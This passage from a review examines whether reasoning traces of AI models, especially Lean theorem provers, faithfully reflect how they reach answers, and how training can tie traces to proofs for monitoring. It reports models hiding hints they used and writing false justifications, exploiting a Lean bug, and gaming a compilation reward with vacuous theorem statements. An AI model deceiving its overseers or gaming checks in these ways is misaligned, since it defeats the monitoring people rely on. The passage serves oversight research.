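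These low figures are less worrying than they look. If a trace derives A correctly and then ends with an unsupported claim that the answer is B, a good model should answer A. Xiong and colleagues accept that ignoring the trace can improve accuracy, but they want models to follow it because monitoring depends on that. Planted mistakes are therefore an awkward test for a prover, since a good prover should reject a false lemma. A better test is to replace the argument in the trace with a different correct one. In the polynomial example, the tester could swap in the argument that uses (x − 1)(x² − 1) and count how many proofs switch to it.

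The models also did some of their reasoning after the trace had ended. Xiong and colleagues compared answers the models gave immediately with answers that followed a written explanation. On the science questions, the explanation changed the answer in 29% to 51% of cases for five of the models and in 16% for QwQ. This may explain mismatches like the one in Case 41, where DeepSeek-R1's trace and output gave different answers. A model writing a Lean script can also reason after the trace, in the script's comments and intermediate lemmas.

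### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

Another method is to change the question rather than the trace. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic's Alignment Science team in 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 by adding a hint to each multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned it.

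Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Hints stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer are more worrying, and for these the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

Training with outcome reward on hard mathematics and coding problems at first made models more likely to mention the hints they used, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. A developer therefore can't rule out that a prover exploited a bug in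 Lean just because its trace doesn't mention one.

Researchers could adapt the test to provers by hiding the key lemma of a proof in the prompt. A trace that presents the lemma as a new idea would be unfaithful, even if every step is valid.

#### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such tests confuse an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A language model carries out many computations in parallel, and a trace has to compress them into a few sentences, so it will leave out some influences even if everything in it is accurate.

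One study tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The hint test classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful, but other tests gave different results for many of the same traces. One of these tests makes the model "unlearn" a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the traces that this test could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

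Zaman and Srivastava also measured whether the hint worked through the trace. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the trace that the model writes without the hint and cₕ the trace it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average over the questions:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures the influence of giving the model the trace from the hinted run without the hint. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for every model and task, although none of these traces mentioned the hint. The traces were therefore more than an afterthought, because they passed on part of the hint's influence.

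This is a good argument against treating every omission as proof that the trace had no effect on the answer. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know why the model gave that answer, because the trace affected it but left out the reason.

Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They drew 128 traces per question and, from those that led to the hinted answer, estimated the chance that at least one in a group of up to 16 mentions the hint. With the professor hint and groups of 16, one model came close to 90%. They take the increase with group size as a sign that the single traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the chance increases with group size even if each trace is unlikely to mention the hint. If every trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A reader normally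 has one trace, which in this example would leave out the hint 87% of the time. For the two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

### Illogical shortcuts in Putnam solutions

Because hints are artificial, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfaithful traces on ordinary questions. In part of the study, six models solved 215 Putnam competition problems whose answers are hard to guess, working in prose without Lean.

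One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers, and the answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but its solution contains no such examination. A real proof could show that a, b and c would always share a common factor that could be divided out forever, which is impossible for positive whole numbers.

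To find such shortcuts, the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and picked out the steps the written argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, and the researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand. The shortcut rate was 17.1 percentage points lower for models with thinking than for their counterparts without it. Shortcuts regularly recurred on certain problems. When the models solved the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% overall.

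Arcuschin and colleagues call the shortcuts unfaithful because the solutions don't acknowledge them, although the stronger models called the same steps illogical when asked in a separate chat. Those answers better support the claim that the steps are invalid than the claim that they are unfaithful, since a model, like a person, may find a flaw in an isolated step that it missed while writing. In the example above, the jump from one failed case to a general claim may accurately record a guess, but the reference to a careful examination looks unfaithful.

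Another part of the study is closer to a direct test. The researchers asked 15 models questions such as whether one place is south of another, then reversed the places and asked again. Answering No to both is a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. For one order it compared the hemispheres, and for the other it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Such systematic contradictions occurred in 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, the lowest rate, and 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, the highest.

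A tester can also ask a prover, in separate runs, to prove a theorem and its negation. Lean should accept a proof of at most one, but the model may argue confidently for both in its traces.

### Provers with and without thinking

The simplest change is to remove the trace, and some developers of provers have published the results. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained a model with one mode that writes a Lean proof directly and another that reasons at length first. The table gives results for the version with 671 billion parameters. A problem counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one attempt.

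| Problems | Attempts per problem | Solved without thinking | Solved with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (school competitions) | 1 | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| miniF2F | 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| miniF2F | 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 1,024 | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench | 1,024 | 16 of 658 | 49 of 658 |

On miniF2F, thinking makes little difference when the model gets one attempt at each problem, but much more when it gets many. One possible reason is that different reasoning traces lead the model to different proofs, which would mean that the trace affects the proof.

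More attempts don't make up for the missing reasoning trace. On miniF2F, the model solved more problems in 32 attempts with thinking than in 8,192 attempts without it. An attempt takes about 6,750 tokens with thinking and 760 without, so the 32 attempts used roughly 216,000 tokens and the 8,192 attempts used over 6 million.

The PutnamBench results should be treated with more caution. Ren and colleagues used Lean 4.9.0, which predates the fix for the `apply?` bug, and at least two of the model's accepted PutnamBench proofs relied on that bug. A smaller version of the model showed the opposite pattern on PutnamBench, solving 23 problems without thinking and 11 with it. That result should be rechecked before anyone relies on it.

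*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* is also no longer near the top. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists a system that reached 95.9% on miniF2F in July 2025, three months after that model. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's predecessor, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), also did better with written reasoning in most settings. There seems to be no comparison of Kimina-Prover with and without written reasoning.

Ma and colleagues got a very different result with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general reasoning model. They filled its thinking block with a single sentence saying it had finished thinking, and the model continued from there. On miniF2F and ProofNet, it solved about as many problems as with its normal trace, with anywhere from 1 to 32 attempts, and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On most of their other tasks, the normal trace helped when the model had only one attempt. Ma and colleagues don't know why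 theorem proving was different.

Ma and colleagues tested one model with its reasoning trace left empty. But the thinking mode of DeepSeek's prover had an additional stage of reinforcement learning, so some of its advantage may come from that training rather than from the written reasoning.

#### Why a gain doesn't show that the model used the trace as written

A trace may help a prover even if most of its content doesn't matter. The prover may need only one lemma from several thousand words. The extra text also gives it more computation before it starts the proof. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when dots replaced the written reasoning, but they tested one model, in 2023, and it had not been trained to use extra tokens.

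While training DeepSeek's prover, Ren and colleagues noticed that its proofs often didn't follow the lemma structure planned in the trace. A trace can help a model find a proof even if the proof doesn't follow the plan, but readers can't rely on the plan to describe the proof.

A model may still reason in writing when its reasoning trace is empty. DeepSeek's larger model often put short comments in its Lean code when it wasn't supposed to think first. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that models can recover reasoning steps after a prefix that marks their thinking as finished. A tester comparing proofs with and without written reasoning should therefore check the output for comments and explanations.

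*Aristotle* (2025) describes a Lean prover that has a hidden trace and writes comments between its tactics. Its developers enforced the comments by hand early in training, and later the reward alone was enough to keep them. The developers conclude that the comments help the search. That is plausible, but the comments could also have persisted because nothing in the reward discouraged them. Removing or swapping the comments would test this more directly.

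Studies that give a prover an informal proof from another source show more clearly that it can use prose. In *ProofCompass* (2025), a specialised prover given an informal proof by another model solved more problems in 32 attempts than it solved alone in 128. *MechMath* (2026) removed the informal proof from a Lean system on four Putnam problems, and the system could no longer prove one of them. Four problems is a very small sample, and neither result shows that a prover follows the reasoning it writes itself.

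### Traces that the model can't do without

A trace should be more informative when the model can't do the task without it. If a model never proves a theorem directly but often proves it after a long trace, the trace must contribute something. Lanham and colleagues suggest this may explain why their model depended on the trace most for algebra problems, which it did badly on without one. The Anthropic researchers concede that their questions were not hard enough to require a trace, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to keep its real reasoning out of the trace.

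However, the same researchers found that models mentioned the hints less often on harder questions. This is compatible with the earlier point because a hint that gives away the answer makes the trace unnecessary, however hard the question is. Difficulty is only a rough guide to whether the model needs the trace, which is what matters.

Running a prover many times on a theorem without thinking is an easy way to estimate whether the trace was necessary. If the prover often succeeds, as DeepSeek's does on most of miniF2F, there is little reason to credit the trace for the proof. If all the accepted proofs are genuine, the same model solved at least 33 PutnamBench problems with thinking that it didn't solve without it. The traces for those problems are the most worth studying. Replacing them with traces of similar length from other theorems would show whether success depends on their content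 or just on the extra computation.

Even when a model needs its reasoning trace, many of the steps can be unnecessary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the final answer after each step of a trace. In several families of reasoning models, the answer usually settled suddenly, often in a single step and well before the trace ended, and later steps didn't change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

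*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 frontier models, including closed ones, in six domains. It counts reasoning as genuine only if the trace improves accuracy and individual steps matter. It calls reasoning that meets neither condition "decoration". Requiring both conditions is sensible, because the reasoning on Lanham's logic problems met only one.

None of these studies used Lean proofs. An answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, whose probability is easy to measure after each step of the reasoning. A theorem has many possible proofs, so the tester would have to track something smaller, such as the choice of the main lemma.

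### Looking inside the model

Tests on the output can't distinguish a model that ignored its written reasoning from one that could reach the same proof with or without it. Looking at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes, may help.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a model's activations. Scalena and colleagues trained probes that detected whether a model had settled on its answer, and these also worked on kinds of task they had not been trained on. Arcuschin and colleagues used probes on the paired questions and found that the activations partly encoded the bias towards Yes or No before the model had written any reasoning. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

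Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to test whether the model uses the information in them. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, did this with school word problems and two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They split the activations into "features", patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, then copied features from a run with a chain-of-thought prompt into a run without one. This made the correct answer more likely in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one.

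Chen and colleagues conclude that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models, but their experiment shows only that worked examples change the model's internal state in a useful way. The chain-of-thought prompt contained three worked examples, and the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the result doesn't show that the model relied on steps it wrote itself.

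Changing activations can also damage more than the reasoning. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) suppressed the most active features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This consistently disrupted the formatting of formulas and final answers, and in thinking mode the model wrote longer but less informative text. In a prover, similar damage could cause syntax errors that make Lean reject proofs whose mathematical idea was unaffected.

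Nobody appears to have published an internal test of trace faithfulness on a Lean prover. The closest study is by Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, who worked with three models that write Lean proofs. They took about 7,400 pairs of prompts from Lean-STaR's data, identical except that one of each pair included informal reasoning. The average difference between the activations gave a vector u, which they added to the activations v while the model was writing a proof:

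v′ = v + 0.8u

This steering raised the number of miniF2F problems solved by InternLM2.5-StepProver from 117 to 162 out of 244. The two other models gained less. On PutnamBench, the best model went from solving 6 problems to solving 7.

The steering vector is the same for every theorem, so it can't contain the idea for any particular proof. It encourages the model to write informal comments and structured proofs, and the comments may then help. But Kirtania and Iyer found that steered models sometimes produced a correct proof after incorrect informal reasoning, and they suggest that steering affects more than the visible text. They didn't measure how often this happened or check whether the proofs depended on the comments.

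One direct test is to train a probe on a prover's activations just before its written reasoning begins, to predict which lemmas the final proof will use. If the probe succeeds on new theorems, the model probably had much of the proof in place before it wrote any reasoning. Researchers would still need to change the written reasoning to find out whether it also affected the proof.

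## Training provers so that reasoning and proof stay connected

A developer can try to connect the trace and the proof during training, instead of only testing the connection afterwards. An outcome reward alone doesn't connect them. The table compares this reward with other methods researchers have tried, usually in addition to it.

| Training signal or rule | What it ties to the proof or output | What it leaves free |
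|---|---|---|
| Reward for an accepted proof | Nothing in the trace | The whole trace |
| Score for each tactic | Nothing in the trace | The whole trace, and whether a tactic is useful |
| Lean's messages inside the trace | Drafts of the proof | The prose around the drafts |
| Planned lemmas must reappear in the proof | The lemma statements | The prose, and whether the proof uses the lemmas |
| Most of the proof's code must appear in the trace | That code | The prose and the remaining code |
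| Reward for traces that predict the output | The trace as a whole, but only statistically | Whether the trace or the output is correct |

### A score for each tactic

With an outcome reward, a proof with twenty good tactics and one bad one earns nothing. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use Lean's own output to score the tactics separately, so they don't need a second model to judge the steps. Their training works like this:

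1. The model writes four proofs of the same theorem.
2. Lean runs each proof for up to 15 seconds. Its parser splits the script into tactics, and its error log shows which ones failed.
3. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic in it scores 1.
4. If Lean rejects the proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05. The tactic with the first error and all later ones score −0.1.
5. The training program subtracts the share of the four proofs that Lean accepted from every score. It applies the result to the first token of each tactic, which is usually the tactic's name. It also applies the ordinary outcome signal to every token of the proof.

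Take the theorem that m × n is even whenever n is even. These are the tactics of a failed proof:

```
rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
use n * k
linarith
```

The line `use n * k` gives the wrong number, since m × n is twice m × k. Lean still accepts the line because n × k has the right type, natural number. The new goal is m × n = n × k + n × k, which is false when m = 1, n = 2 and k = 1, since it becomes 2 = 4. `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, then fails.

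If Lean accepts one of the other three proofs, the program subtracts 0.25 from each score:

| Tactic | Score | After subtracting 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| `rintro` | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| `use n * k` | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| `linarith` | −0.10 | −0.35 |

Each tactic in the accepted proof gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In a failed proof, a tactic that Lean accepts earns no reward, only a slightly smaller penalty. The line that made the proof fail gets the same score as the harmless line before it, and `linarith` gets a lower score because the mistake surfaces there.

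Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, a problem about functions f on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. Lean accepted every step before `omega`, which failed because nine equations about particular numbers can't determine f for every integer. Kim and Yun say their method doesn't penalise the earlier steps, but their formula gives each one a score of −0.05. It would give the same score to a useful step in a failed proof.

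*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) makes the same point more generally. A step can be mathematically true and still be unusable for the current goal, so a reward model for Lean should judge truth and usability together. Such a model might correctly give `use n * k` a low score, but its judgements could be wrong in ways that Lean's error log isn't.

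Accepted proofs have a similar problem, because every tactic in them scores 1, even one that proves a fact the rest of the proof never uses. This could encourage the model to pad its proofs, although Kim and Yun found that average proof length stayed stable.

#### How much the scores help

Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of problems solved with 32 and 64 attempts each.

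| Model and reward | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, before training | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Outcome only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Outcome and tactics | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with extra fine-tuning, before training | 54.9% | 57.2% | 16.8% | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 55.3% | 57.4% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
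| Outcome and tactics | 56.3% | 57.8% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

With 64 attempts, the tactic scores raised STP-Lean's result on miniF2F by 1.3 percentage points over the outcome reward alone, or about three of the 244 problems. They made no difference on ProofNet. The gains are small, but the scores add almost no computation because training already runs Lean on every proof. Tactic scores can't replace the outcome reward, however. On their own, they left STP-Lean at 56.8% on miniF2F, almost exactly its starting score.

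Ji and colleagues tried other ways of grading accepted proofs, with mixed results. Their plain reward for success or failure brought one model to 68.4% on miniF2F with 32 attempts. Adding a reward based on the number of tactics gave 69.2%, and one for powerful tactics such as `ring` gave 68.0%. A reward for progress towards the goal gave 67.2%. It scored each tactic by the share of open goals it removed:

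progress = max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

In the correct proof about even numbers, `rintro` and `use m * k` each leave the number of goals at one, so both score 0. The final `rw` closes the goal and scores 1, although choosing m × k was the proof's main idea.

Both studies used Lean 4.9.0 or a release candidate for it, which predates the fix for the `apply?` bug. A developer should train with a current version and include the axiom check in the reward.

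None of these scores covers reasoning written in prose. Kim and Yun's models write no reasoning trace, and the researchers leave open how to design such rewards for long reasoning.

### Lean code that appears in both the trace and the proof

Ji and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small version of Kimina-Prover with proof drafts and Lean's messages included in its reasoning trace. Its score on miniF2F rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, compared with 65.5% after reinforcement learning without the drafts and messages. A stronger model from DeepSeek gained only one point, from 75.6% to 76.6%.

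The prose between the drafts can still be wrong about the proof. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the model proves that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational. Its first draft converted the assumption that the rational number isn't 0 into a statement about real numbers. Lean rejected the draft because the next step needed the original version. In its trace, the model correctly identified the problem and wrote that it would convert the statement back with the tactic `exact_mod_cast`, but the accepted proof uses the original assumption without any conversion.

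Ren and colleagues used a stricter rule because their model's proofs often departed from the plan in the trace. Early in reinforcement learning, they added a consistency reward that required every lemma planned in the trace to appear in the proof as a `have` line. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems, but don't give a figure. The rule also helps the reader, because Lean then checks every planned lemma. But a proof can satisfy the rule by proving a lemma and never using it. And since the reward applied only early in training, the finished model may depart from its plans again.

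*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a model whose traces mix prose with pieces of Lean code. These pieces must cover at least 60% of the code in the final proof, while the reward remains 1 or 0. If coverage is counted in lines, four lines of a ten-line proof can be absent from the trace, and one of them may contain the main idea. A model can also satisfy the rule by writing the whole proof in the trace, explaining very little in prose, and then copying the proof out.

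The rule compares code with code, so it doesn't test whether the prose is true. In one problem that Kimina-Prover solved, the trace states a false identity involving a sum of squares. For x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, one side is 58 and the other is 144. Lean accepted the proof despite the mistake, as it did with the calculation error in Lean-STaR's example.

#### Where the example traces come from

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually show the model example traces. For Kimina-Prover, Claude wrote these traces from finished proofs, so they are rationalisations, like the thoughts in Lean-STaR's training data.

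Ren and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, wrote a plan and turned it into lemmas with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A smaller prover then proved the lemmas. The researchers kept only theorems that the smaller prover couldn't prove directly but could prove through the lemmas. The plan clearly contributed to these proofs, so they are better examples of connected reasoning. But there were only hundreds of them, and reinforcement learning can still change how the trained model uses its plans.

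### A reward for traces that predict the output

The rules so far depend on Lean code in the trace. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried a reward that also affects the prose. In their Lean experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model translated theorem statements from ProofNet into Lean. It earned the task reward whenever its statement compiled, even if it wrote `theorem foo : True := trivial`, which has nothing to do with the original problem.

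After training on this reward, the model wrote readable traces alongside vacuous statements. A judge model scored the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person can follow them) and coverage (how completely they explain how the model reached its output). The traces scored 4.0 for legibility but only about 1.0 for coverage.

The additional reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much reading the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output, if the reader already knows the problem. For a problem x, a trace t and an output o, it is the average value of

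log P(o | t, x) − log P(o | x)

The second probability is hard to calculate because it covers every trace the model might write. Anwar and colleagues estimated it from the 16 traces t₁, …, t₁₆ that the model wrote for the same problem:

log P(o | t, x) − log [(P(o | t₁, x) + … + P(o | t₁₆, x)) / 16]

Suppose a translation has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average over all 16 traces is about 0.097, so the estimate is log(0.8 / 0.097), or about 2.1 with natural logarithms. A vacuous statement that is equally likely after all 16 traces gets log 1 = 0. The training program divides the estimate by the length of the output, then scales and caps it before adding it to the reward.

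Anwar and colleagues combined this with a monitor reward, which is higher when a second model reads the trace and judges that the first model isn't cheating.

| Reward | Coverage | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| Compilation and monitor | 0.97 | 4.00 |
| Compilation, monitor and mutual information | 2.47 | 4.00 |

The monitor reward didn't improve coverage by itself, so the gain probably came from the mutual information. The full combination also reduced the number of vacuous statements but didn't eliminate them. The study found that monitoring a model's traces can become less reliable during training and that the additional reward helps preserve that reliability, though less clearly in the Lean task.

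Legibility was about 4.0 in all three cases, so a developer who judged traces by how clearly they read would have missed the difference in how well they explained the output.

Mutual information doesn't measure correctness either, so a trace that clearly leads to a wrong translation can score as high as one that leads to a correct translation. Anwar and colleagues also point out that a trace can carry information about the output because it explains a result the model had already reached, or because it contains parts of the output. They found no such copying in the Lean task, but developers should still check for it.

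The reward was tested on translation and might work differently for proofs. If a theorem has one obvious proof, all 16 traces will lead to it and the estimate will be close to 0, even if every trace accurately records the model's work. The reward should be more useful for theorems with several quite different proofs.

### What a developer gives up

A trace that matches the proof may be only a summary of it. The model may settle on a proof before it writes the plan, and then list the lemmas this proof needs. Such a plan can still help a student, but a developer can learn little from it about how the model found the proof.

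Altering the trace would not fully settle this. If a tester replaces a planned lemma with a different correct one, a model trained under Ren and colleagues' rule will probably use the new lemma, because training rewarded it for including whatever the plan contained. The test would show that the proof depends on the written plan, but it would not show how the model chose the original plan.

Requiring formal steps early may also restrict exploration. To write a lemma in Lean, the model has to choose types and definitions, perhaps before it has a clear plan. If the lemma must reappear in the proof, this encourages the model to keep a poor plan. Less exploration is a drawback because provers often get many attempts at a theorem, and varied attempts are more likely to include one that works.

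The evidence for this drawback is only indirect. Kim and Yun found that training with both outcome and tactic rewards made the model's choices less varied than training with either alone. On ProofNet, STP-Lean's advantage over outcome-only training was 1.2 percentage points with 32 attempts and disappeared with 64. Less variety could explain this, but so could chance, and the other model kept its advantage. Ren and colleagues reported better accuracy on complex theorems, which suggests that requiring a plan can help more than it restricts.

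A reasonable compromise is to let the model explore freely in prose, then have it write a final list of lemmas and require the proof to include each one. A program can check that the main proof depends on every lemma listed. The exploration before the list remains unchecked, so this method suits readers who want a reliable explanation more than developers who want to monitor the model.

The outcome reward is enough for someone who only wants accepted proofs, and tactic scores can supplement it with little overhead. For monitoring, mutual information looks more promising than the format rules because it covers the prose as well as the code. But the evidence in Lean comes from one small model that translated statements, so a developer should test it on a prover before relying on it.
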